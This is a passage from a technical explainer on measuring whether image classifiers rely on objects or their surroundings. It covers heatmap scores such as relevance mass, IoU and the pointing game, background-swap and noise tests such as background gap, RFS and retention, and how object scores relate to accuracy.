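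Multiplying a whole heatmap by a constant leaves relevance mass unchanged, but adding the same amount to every value changes it. If the lowest value is negative and is raised to 0, every former zero becomes positive, so a large area of irrelevant water gains a share of the total. Nam and Lee (2022), in *Gradient Hedging for Intensively Exploring Salient Interpretation beyond Neuron Activation*, rescale heatmaps to between 0 and 1 before they calculate the outside-inside ratio, because negative values can make the ratio meaningless. On the grid with the two negative cells, this gives 0.47, compared with 0.22 when the negative values are set to zero. Raising all the values pushes the ratio towards 1, so the 0.979 that they report for one version of LRP doesn't necessarily mean that it highlighted the context almost as strongly as the object.

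Replacing negative values with zero makes sense for locating the evidence for "ship", but taking absolute values is arguably better for measuring how much the classifier relies on the object. If a patch of water lowers the ship score, the classifier's output depends on the water, and a heatmap score that discards the patch will overstate how much the classifier relies on the ship.

Fresz and colleagues keep the signs of the heatmap values and score each pixel as correct or incorrect. In their mosaics, positive values on the target class and negative values on the other photographs both count as correct. This gives the altered grid an accuracy of 16/24, or 0.67. The rule suits a mosaic, where the other photographs show different things and may well count against the label. In an ordinary photograph, there is no reason for water to count against "ship", so a negative value there is not obviously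 correct.

For colour pictures, many methods give separate values for red, green and blue, which must be combined before scoring. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways to combine them. Summing the squared values generally gave the best relevance mass, while taking the largest absolute value gave the best rank accuracy. Squaring gives high values more weight and faint noise less, so it can raise the mass without moving the peaks.

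### Resolution

A coarse heatmap like Grad-CAM's can have a much lower relevance mass than a fine one. Suppose an attribution method spreads the relevance in each quarter of the grid evenly over that quarter's four cells. The quarters have totals of 5, 9, 4 and 2. Each contains exactly one cell of the ship, so the ship receives a quarter of the total relevance. The relevance mass falls from 0.60 to 0.25, the same as for a uniform heatmap. If the ship had filled one of the quarters exactly, the mass would not have changed.

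Raatikainen and Rahtu tested Grad-CAM on ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, with photographs of everyday scenes from the COCO collection. On average, 30.5% of the heatmap was on the right class of object, but only 11.9% for objects that covered less than a tenth of the picture. They suggest that the pointing game favours convolutional networks because it doesn't measure how blurred the heatmaps are. The pointing game and the Weighting Game can also rank methods differently. On the same network, Guided Backpropagation scored higher than Ablation-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, on the Weighting Game (24.5% to 21.1%) but lower on the pointing game (25.9% to 29.3%).

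Comparing a coarse method with a fine one is fairer after averaging the fine heatmap down to the coarse grid. This removes any advantage due to resolution alone, but small objects may then be impossible to score with either method.

### Threshold

IoU needs a cut-off between highlighted and unhighlighted pixels, and there is no natural choice. On the grid, a cut-off at one tenth of the maximum gives an IoU of 0.50, and a cut-off at half gives 0.60. At three quarters, only the 5 and the two 4s remain and the IoU is 0.40. At nine tenths, only the 5 remains and the IoU is 0. Someone who tried all four and published only the best would report 0.60, even though the heatmap's peak is on a buoy.

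Another common rule is to keep a fixed share of the pixels, such as the top 10%. This guarantees some mismatch, because the highlighted area is the same size in every picture while the objects vary in size. If an object covers 40% of the picture, the IoU cannot exceed 0.25 even when every highlighted pixel is on the object. Rank accuracy avoids this problem by keeping as many pixels as the object has. If a study uses IoU, a curve over many thresholds is more informative than one number.

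### Object size and position

A larger object contains more of the heatmap by chance. The ship fills 25% of the grid, so a uniform heatmap has a relevance mass of 0.25, and the observed 0.60 is 2.4 times that. If the pixels are ranked at random, rank accuracy and the pointing game also average 0.25. Klotz and colleagues describe the extreme case, where the class covers the entire picture and the share of top pixels in the mask is therefore 1 for every heatmap. Such full coverage is common in aerial images of forest or farmland.

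Size also affects comparisons within one dataset. In the rendered scenes of Arras and colleagues, the relevance mass of plain gradients rose from 0.49 for all objects to 0.82 for objects larger than 1,000 pixels (about 6% of the picture). The uniform baseline explains little of this rise because it is still small for objects of that size. Selecting larger objects also left out many partly hidden ones, which may have made the questions easier.

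Dividing by the object's share of the picture is a simple correction, but it has a ceiling that depends on size. A ship that fills 25% of the picture can reach at most 4 times the baseline, while one that fills 80% can reach only 1.25 times. For a heatmap without negative values, the outside-inside ratio already contains a correction for size. If $m$ is the relevance mass and $a$ is the object's share of the picture, then

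$$\text{outside-inside ratio}=\frac{a\,(1-m)}{m\,(1-a)}$$

For the grid this is (0.25 × 0.40)/(0.60 × 0.75), or 0.22 as before. The two corrections can give conflicting results. With the looser box, which fills 37.5% of the grid, the mass is 2.27 times the baseline, slightly worse than with the mask, but the outside-inside ratio is better, at 0.11. Both scores also improve when the picture includes more empty surroundings. With the twelve extra cells of sky, the mass of 0.60 would be 4.2 times the baseline. The simplest solution is to publish the uncorrected mass next to the object's share of the picture so readers can compare them.

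Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, and Arras and colleagues note that pointing to the centre of the picture does well in the pointing game. The ship on the grid is also in the centre. Suppose a heatmap were the same for every photograph and every classifier, with 3 in each of the four middle cells and 1 in each of the others. Its relevance mass on this grid would be 12/24, or 0.50, so a score of 0.60 is not impressive.

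One can build such a baseline from the average of all the object masks in the dataset, or by scoring each mask against the heatmap of a different photograph. The second option keeps the method's general biases, such as a tendency to highlight the centre or a particular degree of blur, and removes only the match between heatmap and photograph. If the swapped heatmaps score 0.55 and the real ones 0.60, most of the score does not depend on where the object is in the individual photograph.

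The choice of pictures can have an equally large effect. Nam and Lee played the pointing game with Grad-CAM and the VGG-16 network on COCO photographs. The hit rate was 54.2% when they included every object that people had labelled, and 72.7% when they included only the labels that the network had predicted. If the network fails to recognise an object, there is little reason to expect the heatmap for that object to lie on it. Averages can also hide a wide spread. Arras and colleagues found an average of 0.71 for Integrated Gradients, but the median was 0.81 and the standard deviation was 0.27, so a minority of pictures scored far lower than the rest.

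### Changing several settings at once

Karagoz and colleagues studied how much such choices matter in combination. They used classifiers for four image collections: drawings of flat shapes, three-dimensional shapes, brain MRI slices and chest CT scans. They derived three other references from each object mask: the object's outline, a bounding box and a small marker in the middle. They compared the heatmaps of four methods (Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and plain gradients) with each reference.

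Their main comparison used IoU, the pointing game, relevance mass and the Hausdorff distance, which measures how far apart two shapes are. Each score had a "soft" version, which uses the heatmap's actual values, and a "hard" version. For most of the scores, the hard version keeps the top 10% of pixels and treats them all alike. The soft pointing game is worth explaining because it connects two of the scores above:

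$$\frac{\sum_{i\in M}A_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_i A_i^{\alpha}}$$

With $\alpha=1$, this score is relevance mass. As $\alpha$ grows, the highest values dominate, and the score approaches the ordinary pointing game result. On the 4 by 4 grid, the score is 0.60 for $\alpha=1$ and 0.49 for $\alpha=4$, and it approaches 0 as $\alpha$ increases further.

For each attribution method, Karagoz and colleagues ranked the four references by average standardised score, once with the soft versions and once with the hard ones. They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. The average tau was 0.67 for the flat shapes, 0.42 for both the three-dimensional shapes and the brain scans, and −0.17 for the chest scans. The best-scoring reference changed for one of the four methods on the flat shapes, one on the brain scans, two on the three-dimensional shapes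 and three on the chest scans.

Most users care more about which method has the highest average score, and that can depend on whether the scores are soft or hard. With the full object mask as the reference, Integrated Gradients came first on the three-dimensional shapes under the soft scores but third under the hard scores, where Grad-CAM came first. On the brain scans, Guided Grad-CAM came first under the soft scores and Grad-CAM under the hard scores. The order did not change on the flat shapes. The researchers resampled the test pictures 1,000 times and found the soft results mostly stable, so the choice of pictures probably doesn't explain these reversals. Several results were less certain on the chest scans, only 50 of which had masks.

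They also varied the share of pixels that the hard scores keep, from the top 1% to all of them. The pointing game was unaffected, IoU and relevance mass changed moderately, and the Hausdorff distance changed most. The scores lose their meaning when they keep every pixel. The IoU, for example, is then the object's share of the picture, whatever the heatmap looks like.

They recommend matching the score to the type of heatmap, for example by using IoU and masks for compact heatmaps and other scores for scattered or edge-like ones. This may help describe what a method does well, but it is risky for judging whether a classifier relies on an object. A heatmap that traces edges will match an outline well, and some methods trace edges even for an untrained network. It is safer to choose the reference and the score before looking at the heatmaps and to use the same ones for every method.

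### Naming the highlighted context

A relevance mass of 0.60 means that 40% of the heatmap is in the context, but it doesn't show which part of the context. On the grid, one cell accounts for most of that 40%. If that cell is a buoy, the user has a specific suspicion to check. The user would need to respond differently if the 40% were spread over scattered specks of water.

Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, propose Segment Attribution Tables for this purpose. A segmentation model divides each photograph into named regions, such as "person", "rock" and "water". For each region the software calculates the average heatmap value,

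$$\bar a_k=\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i\in M_k}A_i$$

where $M_k$ is the mask of region $k$ and $n_k$ is its number of pixels. It then drops any minus sign from the average and ranks the regions. An average on its own is hard to interpret because its scale depends on the method, the network and the data, so Hinns and Martens compare regions by rank and combine the ranks over many pictures. The grid would give this table:

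| Region | Cells | Total | Average | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buoy | 1 | 5 | 5.00 | 1 |
| Ship | 4 | 12 | 3.00 | 2 |
| Water | 11 | 3 | 0.27 | 3 |

They tried the tables on photographs of people doing things in typical places, such as climbing on a rock wall, diving under water and fishing at the water's surface. One network was trained on these photographs alone. A second was also trained on pictures of the same activities in other places, along with cropped and mirrored copies. The person ranked first in only one of the six tables (three actions, two networks). For all three actions, the person was more important in the second network than in the first, and regions such as rock, water and sea were generally less important.

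A second experiment measured how common a shortcut has to be before it shows up in heatmaps. Hinns and Martens trained networks to distinguish horses from zebras and put a watermark in a random corner of some of the zebra photographs. They then made LRP heatmaps for test pictures that all had a watermark, and ranked the watermark against eleven body parts, such as the eyes and mane. With no watermarks in the training pictures, its average rank was 9.5 out of 12. It was 9.7 when 10% of the zebras had one, 5.0 at 15%, 3.9 at 20% and 2.3 at 25%. At 25%, the networks' accuracy on pictures with and without watermarks differed by only 3.6 percentage points. When every zebra in training had a watermark, the difference was 50 points, because the networks called every picture without one a horse.

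The watermark appeared in the table because Hinns and Martens had included it among the twelve names they gave the segmentation model to look for. They based the list on suggestions from ChatGPT and replaced "neck" with "watermark" for this experiment. The model can also choose the regions itself, but it may then overlook or mislabel the one that matters. Relevance mass avoids this problem because it counts everything outside the object mask as context, named or not.

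Missing regions also affect the ranks. The segmentation model found teeth in only 26 of 100 chihuahua photographs. In one of the analyses, teeth had an average rank of 2.65 across those 26, close to the ranks of the eyes and nose. Counting teeth as last in the other 74 worsened the average rank to 7.78. Hinns and Martens report both averages because the second could hide a rare shortcut in the same way.

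Dropping the minus sign after averaging means that a region that counts strongly against the label ranks as high as one that counts equally strongly for it. It also lets positive and negative values within a region cancel. If half of a region has the value 2 and the other half −2, the average is zero, and the region looks irrelevant although the classifier may depend on both halves.

Averages per pixel also favour small regions. The buoy outranks the ship, although the ship's total is more than twice as large. Klotz and colleagues found an extreme case in an aerial image with farmland and a smaller built-up area. The network gave both labels similar scores, and LRP distributed about the same total for each. Pixel values reached 0.18 in the heatmap for the built-up area but only 0.02 in the one for farmland, where the total was spread over many more pixels. A low average for a large region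 such as the sea is therefore weak evidence that the classifier ignores it. The tables of Hinns and Martens also record each region's size and total, so a user can check whether the sea has a low average only because it is large.

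## Testing reliance by altering the object or its surroundings

An object score describes a heatmap, which is only an estimate of what the classifier uses. A tester can instead change the picture and run the classifier again. This test needs no attribution method, so its result cannot be an artefact of one. Suppose the tester replaces the sea behind the cargo ship with a car park. If the probability of "ship" falls from 0.95 to 0.30, the classifier's answer depended on the sea, because the ship's own pixels have not changed.

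Occlusion heatmaps use the same principle with small patches. Tests of object reliance alter the whole object or the whole context at once, and they usually measure accuracy over thousands of pictures. They need an object mask for each picture. They also need edits that change only the intended part, which are hard to make.

### Four measures

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, cut objects out of their photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds. In one set of pictures, the new background comes from another photograph of the same class, so a ship gets another ship's sea. In a second set, it comes from a class picked at random, so the ship may end up in a flower bed. The background gap is the difference in accuracy:

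$$\text{background gap}=a_{\text{same class}}-a_{\text{random class}}$$

Comparing the random set with the original photographs would exaggerate the effect, because pasted pictures also have rough edges and traces of the old background. Both pasted sets have these flaws, so the flaws largely cancel out in the gap between the two sets.

A milder method leaves everything in place and adds noise, a random change to every pixel value, to either the object or the context. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, turn the two resulting accuracies into relative foreground sensitivity (RFS). Let $a_c$ be the accuracy with noise on the context, $a_o$ the accuracy with noise on the object, and $\bar a$ their average. Then

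$$\mathrm{RFS}=\frac{a_c-a_o}{2\min(\bar a,\;1-\bar a)}$$

RFS runs from −1 to 1, and a positive value means that noise on the object does more harm. Two made-up models show what the denominator does:

| | $a_c$ | $a_o$ | Gap | Average | Largest possible gap | RFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Model B | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

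Accuracy cannot exceed 1, so a model with an average accuracy of 0.75 can have a gap of at most 0.50, from accuracies of 1.00 and 0.50. Model A's gap is 40% of that maximum. A model with an average of 0.50 can have a gap of up to 1.00, from accuracies of 1.00 and 0, and model B's gap is only 20% of that maximum. Without dividing by the maximum, a model that stays accurate when noise is added anywhere in the image would seem equally sensitive to noise in the object and in its context, just because its gap has to be small.

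The division also magnifies small gaps between accuracies near 0 or 1. Accuracies of 0.99 and 0.97 give an RFS of 0.50, higher than model A's, although neither kind of noise has much effect. The formula also treats 0 as the lowest possible accuracy, whereas guessing among ten classes gives about 0.10. For both reasons, reports should give the two accuracies alongside the RFS.

Meivar and Avidan (2026), in *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free*, replace everything outside the object mask with plain grey and report the share of the original accuracy that remains. They call this object-only retention:

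$$\text{retention}=\frac{a_{\text{object only}}}{a_{\text{full image}}}$$

The ratio flatters weak models. One network in their study fell from 24.1% to 13.7%, which gives a respectable retention of 57%.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, also test the model on pictures without the object, which contain only the shortcut. Their foreground preference is

$$\Phi=a_{\text{object only}}-a_{\text{context only}}$$

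A negative value means that the model is more accurate on the context alone than on the object alone. Dembinsky and colleagues interpret the difference alongside both accuracies, since it can rise if the model gets better on objects or worse on context.

Some results on wild animals show why this matters. Upadhyay, Algasov and colleagues (2026), in *CounterFactual Retrieval for Evidence-Aware Individual Animal Identification*, tested whether networks could find another photograph of the same individual. They repeated the search with only the animal visible, and with only the background or the animal's outline. These are the success rates for one network, DINOv3, with the preference worked out from them:

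| Collection | Full image | Animal only | Shortcut only | Random guess | Foreground preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StripeSpotter | 82.1% | 81.6% | 3.2% | 3.0% | 78.4 points |
| BrownBearHeads | 99.0% | 98.7% | 72.4% | 1.6% | 26.3 points |
| Saimaa seal | 46.6% | 24.4% | 39.1% | 0.7% | −14.7 points |

On StripeSpotter, the system can identify animals from their bodies alone but not from their surroundings. For the bears, either is usually enough. The seals are harder to identify from their bodies than from their surroundings, which is a concern for anyone planning to use the system at a new site.

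Context-only accuracy measures how well a model can classify a picture from its context alone. As the bears also show, the model may not need that context when the bear is in view. Upadhyay and colleagues therefore treat a high shortcut score as a warning about the pictures, not as proof that the model has failed. In *Time for a Background Check!*, Sehwag, Oak and colleagues (2020) tested 32 ImageNet networks and found that context-only accuracy did not rise together with reliance on the background when the object was visible. With the object hidden behind a white patch, a small network was right on 0.89% of pictures and a very large one on 5.88%, but the stronger networks lost less accuracy when the background changed and the object stayed.

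### ImageNet-9

Xiao and colleagues built ImageNet-9 in 2020 to measure the background gap and related quantities. It has nine broad classes, such as dog, vehicle and insect, with 5,045 training pictures and 450 test pictures in each. A standard program found the outlines of the objects. The networks they tested are now old, but the design is still useful, because it allows several measures to be compared on one network. The following accuracies are for a ResNet-50 trained on a larger set of photographs from the same nine classes:

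| Test pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.3% |
| Object on another background of its own class | 89.9% |
| Object on black | 84.1% |
| Object on a background of a random class | 75.6% |
| Background only, with strips of background over the object | 43.6% |

Random guessing would give 11.1% accuracy. The background gap is 14.3 points, the retention is 87% and the foreground preference is 40.5 points. Moving the object to another suitable background alone lowered accuracy by 6.4 points, so comparing the random backgrounds with the original photographs would overstate the effect of misleading backgrounds as 20.7 points. This network was more accurate when the object was on black than when it was on a random background.

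The gap was 13 to 22 points for the networks that Xiao and colleagues trained on the nine classes, and 6 to 14 points for networks trained on all of ImageNet. In their tests, neither finer classes nor more training pictures explained much of this difference.

They also searched for the most misleading background for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the classifier answer with the background's class. The most misleading insect background did this for 52% of the non-insect objects. These are worst cases, so they don't show how often backgrounds mislead the classifier in ordinary use.

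They also report that about 35% of the photographs needed their background, meaning that the network classified the original correctly but got it wrong with a random background. This figure doesn't control for errors caused by the pasting itself. The same network lost 12 points of accuracy even when objects were pasted onto backgrounds of their own class, so the true share is probably lower.

To check the method, Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects with random backgrounds. Its accuracy was almost the same with same-class backgrounds (71.3%) and random ones (71.5%), as it should be when backgrounds give no clue to the label during training.

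### RIVAL10

Moayeri and colleagues compared types of network using RIVAL10, a collection of about 26,000 ImageNet pictures in ten classes, including ships. Paid online workers outlined the whole object and up to 18 attributes, such as wings, wheels and text. The researchers kept the weights of existing networks fixed and trained only a new final layer for the ten classes. Every network then got more than 90% of the unaltered test pictures right, so large differences in basic ability do not distort the comparison. The researchers added noise to about 5,000 test pictures at seven strengths, with ten random draws at each.

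The networks were mostly ResNets, which are convolutional, and vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and combine information from all of them at every layer. RFS was lowest for ResNets given adversarial training, in which the training pictures include small alterations designed to cause errors. This surprised Moayeri and colleagues because earlier work had linked reliance on backgrounds to being easily fooled by such alterations.

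Networks trained with SimCLR came next. SimCLR trains a network without labels to match two altered copies of the same picture. Training with CLIP, which matches pictures with captions, also tended to lower RFS. Among transformers, the DeiT models scored well below the ViT models, which have a similar design but learned from more pictures with less artificial alteration. The transformers' RFS rose as the noise got stronger, while the ResNets' RFS hardly changed.

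Noise on a large background changes more pixels than noise on a small object, which could bias the result. Moayeri and colleagues repeated the test with noise scaled to correct for this and got similar results. Turning the backgrounds grey also supported the same conclusion, since adversarially trained ResNets and SimCLR networks lost the most accuracy.

RFS depended as much on the class as on the network. For ships, noise on the background often reduced accuracy more than noise on the ship did. A single RFS for a whole test set can hide a class like this.

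Moayeri and colleagues also made Grad-CAM heatmaps for the same networks. They kept the pixels above half of each heatmap's maximum and calculated the intersection over union between these pixels and the object mask. The average was similar across networks, even though their RFS differed widely. Ranking these networks by heatmap overlap would have missed most of the difference in how noise on the object and noise on the context affected them.

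Grad-CAM is coarse and intersection over union is strict, so relevance mass on a finer heatmap might have separated the networks better. The heatmaps were more useful for finding specific cues to investigate in individual pictures. The researchers ranked the pictures by the average heatmap value on the object minus the average on the context, lowest first. The top results included ships with highlighted water and coast, and birds with highlighted twigs and feeders.

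### Results from 2026

Newer networks still depend on context, though how much varies greatly with the task and object size. Meivar and Avidan tested ten backbones, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. For each object, they averaged the network's features over the object mask and looked for the most similar object among about 845,000 others in COCO photographs. The search succeeded if the closest match belonged to the same category. The mask and the database never changed, so any difference in the result came from the pixels outside the object.

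Retention ranged from 28% to 67%. The best backbone, a large version of DINOv2, fell from 88.2% to 59.3% when only the object was visible. The convolutional network in the group kept 66%, so the effect is not limited to transformers. Retention rose with object size. Averaged over the ten backbones, it was 20% for the smallest third of the objects, 42% for the middle third and 80% for the largest.

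The object in the query lost its surroundings, but the objects in the database kept theirs. As Meivar and Avidan point out, the mismatch between a masked picture and ordinary ones therefore accounts for part of any drop in retention. They add that some of the lost context was useful evidence about the category, and whether using it is a fault is a separate question.

In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) found that placing objects on black, white or noise backgrounds reduced ImageNet classifiers' accuracy by about 12 to 16 points, a smaller loss than in the COCO results. Much of the difference is probably because ImageNet objects tend to be large and central. When the object was removed and the hole filled in, six representative models still chose the right label out of 1,000 for 13.3% of the pictures on average.

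Their main experiment replaced the usual choice between matching and random backgrounds with a scale. The last layer of a classifier holds one list of weights for each class, and similar lists belong to classes that the classifier treats as similar. For weight lists $u_i$ and $u_j$, the distance between two classes is

$$D_{ij}=1-\frac{u_i\cdot u_j}{\lVert u_i\rVert\,\lVert u_j\rVert}$$

Bersch and colleagues standardised these distances and averaged them over ten classifiers. They then pasted objects onto 260 backgrounds to make almost 954,000 pictures, and ranked each object by its distance from the class originally in the scene. Accuracy fell as the distance grew in all 35 models, and was 9 to 19 points lower for the farthest classes than for the nearest.

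Some individual backgrounds, mostly scenes with roads, furniture or buildings, had the opposite effect. The steady decline also depended on the choice of distance measure, since those based on word meanings gave curves of a different shape. The result therefore applies to similarity as image classifiers learn it, which may not match a person's idea of what belongs together.

In some images that a transformer misclassified, many of the patches, examined one by one inside the network, pointed to the correct object. The correct label was among the network's top five in 98.7% of these cases. Information about an object can therefore be present in the network without determining the answer, and a heatmap method that detects this information would give the wrong impression of what the answer depends on.

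In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) tested five object detectors on single-object pictures after replacing the background with a natural scene that contained no detectable objects. The number of missed objects rose by 90% to 227%, the detectors drew 31% to 44% fewer boxes, and false detections became rarer. The detectors mostly failed by proposing no box, whereas a classifier, which must always choose a label, would have given a wrong one. The rise in misses is relative to each detector's original number, so a detector that missed few objects at the start can show a very large rise.

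They measured how well an object $o$ suits a scene $s$ by how often the two occur together:

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(o,s)=\frac{\log_2 P(o,s)-\log_2\big(P(o)\,P(s)\big)}{-\log_2 P(o,s)}$$

The suitability score is 0 if the object and scene occur together as often as chance would predict. A pizza scores 0.87 in a pizzeria and −0.18 in a Zen garden. Detection worked best near the middle of the scale and got worse towards both ends. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that in a very suitable scene, the detector has learned to associate the object with a particular size, position or lighting, which a pasted object lacks. This is a conjecture, but it would explain why their curve peaks while Bersch and colleagues' curve falls steadily. The two studies also measure suitability differently, so the curves need not agree.

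Vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, differ in how they respond when the background is removed. In *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models*, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026) asked two of these models to name an object from eight options, once in the full scene and once on a grey background. Without the scene, InternVL3.5-14B's accuracy fell from 91% to 76%, but LLaVA 1.5-13B's rose from 62% to 71%. Vilas and colleagues think the scene distracted LLaVA. The grey background may also have helped by showing which of the many things in the room the question was about.

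### Pictures unlike the training data

Grey surroundings raise the same doubt as the covered pixels in a deletion curve, because accuracy may fall due to the grey and not the missing sea. The problem is visible when the classifier confuses objects with things that usually appear against backgrounds like the fill. In the study by Meivar and Avidan, the grey acted as a context of its own. Objects whose searches failed had become more similar to things usually photographed against plain backgrounds, and a third of the new errors were matches with kites, which people mostly photograph against the sky.

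The best control is to repeat the test with several fills and at least one real scene. Meivar and Avidan tried black, blurred and scrambled surroundings, and the ranking of the ten backbones stayed nearly the same, with rank correlations of 0.97, 0.94 and 0.92. The ranking also stayed similar when they switched from search to ordinary classification, with a correlation of 0.87. In a different image collection, they pasted objects into random real scenes, and all ten backbones did worse. Eight lost at least as much as they had with grey surroundings, so the grey alone cannot explain the effect.

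Individual scores were less stable than the ranking. Using a blur instead of a grey fill raised the retention of the two strongest self-supervised backbones by 9 to 12 points. Scrambling the pixels, which keeps the colours but destroys the layout, removed this gain, so the blur had evidently left some of the scene recognisable. The choice of fill also mattered for detectors. In ContextShift, a plain colour raised the number of missed objects by 13% on average, and soft, cloud-like noise raised it by 32%.

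Another control is to retrain part of the model. Moayeri and colleagues trained a new final layer on pictures with grey backgrounds so that each network could adapt to them. Only the transformers then classified the grey pictures about as well as ordinary ones. The other networks' features had lost information that a new final layer could not recover. That information may have come from the missing background, but the grey could also have disrupted the earlier layers, whose weights stayed fixed.

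In one analysis of detectors, Zlotnikov and colleagues used unedited COCO photographs and sorted 36,335 objects into five groups by how well they suited the scene. Detection was again best in the middle group. Compared with that group, average precision, a standard measure of detection quality, was 23 to 35% lower in the least suitable group and 6 to 14% lower in the most suitable one. Objects in these groups may also differ in other ways, such as size, so this result can supplement the tests on edited pictures but cannot replace them.

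### Outlines and edges

Filling a ship with black removes its colour and texture but leaves its outline. A classifier that recognises the outline will score well on "context only" pictures without using the context. Xiao and colleagues made background-only pictures in two ways, blacking out either the object's exact shape or a rectangle covering it. The ResNet-50 described above got 55.8% right with the shape blacked out and 34.0% with the rectangle. The rectangle also hides some background, which explains part of the difference, but much of it probably comes from the outline.

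Even a rectangle covering the object reveals how large and how long the object was. A network trained only on objects against black still classified about 23% of the background-only pictures correctly, twice the rate of guessing. Covering the object with strips of its surroundings gave a similar result, so this fill did not remove the clue either.

Testers can expose the problem with a silhouette, a picture in which both the object and its surroundings are flat colours. If the model does well on silhouettes, the outline alone is informative. Upadhyay and colleagues make a silhouette of every animal. They count the outline as a shortcut for species with a distinctive coat, but not for whales, which people identify by the shape of their tail flukes.

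A generative program can paint over the object, but it may put the same kind of object back because it has learned which things usually appear together. Xiao and colleagues worried that, after they removed an insect from a picture of a flower, the program would fill the hole with another insect. Bersch and colleagues did use such a program, but a person chose the area to remove and discarded any result that looked wrong. Incomplete masks can also leave objects in the image. Sehwag and colleagues mention photographs of several ants in which only some had a bounding box, so ants remained in the "background".

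Pasting an object into a picture adds artificial edges, which matter most if they differ between the conditions being compared. Bersch and colleagues checked 18 properties, such as size, position and raggedness of the outline, and none had a correlation above 0.027 with the distance between object and background. Accuracy fell by 14.5 points before they adjusted for placement, size and the difficulty of each background and cut-out, and by 9.9 points after. In a separate set of 30,000 pictures, they measured the jump in brightness and colour at the object's edge. Adjusting for this jump changed the slope only from −0.585 to −0.583 points per 100 ranks. They could not rule out that distant pairs also clash in other ways, such as in lighting or perspective.

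### Context inside the object's features

Some systems run the whole photograph through a network and then keep only the features at the object's position. This does not remove the context, because each layer mixes information from neighbouring positions. By the last layer, the features at a boat's hull also reflect the water around it. The retention test exposes this mixing by keeping the object's pixels and position fixed, changing the surroundings before the network processes the picture, and checking whether the object's features change. Vilas and colleagues compared each object's internal features with and without its scene in the vision-language models LLaVA and InternVL. The average cosine similarity was 0.57 for LLaVA and 0.68 for InternVL, where 1 would mean that removing the scene changed only the overall size of the features.

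Removing the surroundings beforehand does not remove all information about the scene either, because a model can often infer the scene from the object. Shown a single object on a grey background, the models chose the right scene from eight options in 58.6% and 53.4% of cases, against 12.5% for guessing, and told indoors from outdoors in 93.8% and 85.0%. Even when they misidentified the object, LLaVA named the right scene 41.8% of the time and InternVL 31.0%. An object-only score therefore measures performance without the context's pixels, but the model may still use what it has learned about where such objects occur. Asking the model for the scene, as Vilas and colleagues did, shows how much it can infer about the scene from the object alone.

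### Cues that no mask separates

All of these tests assume that outlining the object separates evidence in the object from evidence in its surroundings. A colour cast breaks this assumption because it affects both. If most of the ship photographs in the training data came from a camera with a blue tint, a ship cut out of its background would still be tinted. A classifier that used only the tint could then have high object-only accuracy. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) uses a deliberately extreme case, a collection of small photographs called Tinted-CIFAR10, in which every class has its own tint.

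Dembinsky and colleagues built a controlled version with pictures of clothes on photographic backgrounds. In the training pictures, the tint matched the label 50%, 80% or 95% of the time. They tested each network on pictures with the same pattern of tints and on pictures with tints assigned at random. As the tint matched the label more often in training, accuracy rose on the patterned pictures and fell on the random ones. The difference in accuracy between the two test sets shows reliance on the tint without requiring a mask.

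A tester can also recolour real photographs, where nobody assigned the tints, for example by giving ship photographs the average colour of aeroplane photographs and vice versa. If accuracy drops much more than it does after an equally strong colour change within the same class, the classifier relies on the tint. The same comparison works for blur, film grain and compression marks, which also cover both the object and its surroundings.

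## Whether object scores rise and fall with accuracy

If classifiers recognise ships by looking at ships, we might expect more accurate ones to have more of their heatmap on the ship. Samek and colleagues wrote in 2015 that, in their experience, heatmaps become more intuitive as accuracy rises. Their explanation was that a well-trained network captures the relevant structures in a picture, while a poorly trained one relies on overall image statistics.

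One study tested a version of this idea on a single network at successive points in its training on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The measure, taken from a deletion curve, was the average drop in the class score as random values replaced the highest-ranked patches. This average drop tended to grow as the network became more accurate.

The average drop in score would also rise if the network got better at using the water, so it isn't an object score. A network that starts with higher scores can also have a larger drop. Samek and colleagues warned that a heatmap need not focus on the object, since context can be very important for classification. They left a thorough study of the relationship to later research.

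### Five comparisons

The claim that object scores go up with accuracy can mean at least five things, depending on what varies:

| What varies | What a positive correlation might offer | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Images, for one classifier | A warning that a particular answer is doubtful | Large objects are easier to recognise and contain more of any heatmap |
| Classes, for one classifier | A list of classes to inspect for shortcuts | Classes differ in object size and in how typical their surroundings are |
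| Checkpoints, which are copies of one network saved during training | Evidence that the network comes to use the object as it learns | The heatmaps become less noisy for other reasons |
| Models | A reason to choose the more accurate model | An attribution method suits some kinds of network better than others |
| Training sets, for one type of network | Evidence of what in the data makes a network use the object | The test pictures happen to favour one training set |

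Object scores and accuracy can be related differently across pictures than across networks. For example, every network in a group could be more accurate on pictures where its object score is high, even though the most accurate network has the lowest average score.

### Images and classes

The best-documented comparison across images uses chest X-rays. Researchers trained convolutional networks to recognise ten findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, and radiologists outlined each finding. The researchers then turned Grad-CAM heatmaps into outlines and measured their overlap with the radiologists' outlines as intersection over union (IoU). The rank correlation between the network's probability for a finding and the IoU was 0.285 over all ten findings and 0.690 for fluid around the lungs alone.

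Part of this correlation probably comes from how the IoU was calculated. If the probability was below a cut-off, the researchers treated the heatmap as empty, which made the IoU zero no matter which area was highlighted. The pointing game had no such rule, and its results correlated positively with the probability in only four of the ten findings. Confidence is also an imperfect substitute for accuracy, because a network can be confident and wrong.

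On the same X-rays, a regression line for IoU rose by 0.57 from the smallest to the largest examples of a finding, and IoU was lower for long or irregular shapes. Grad-CAM's coarse grid would produce this pattern even if the network used every finding equally well.

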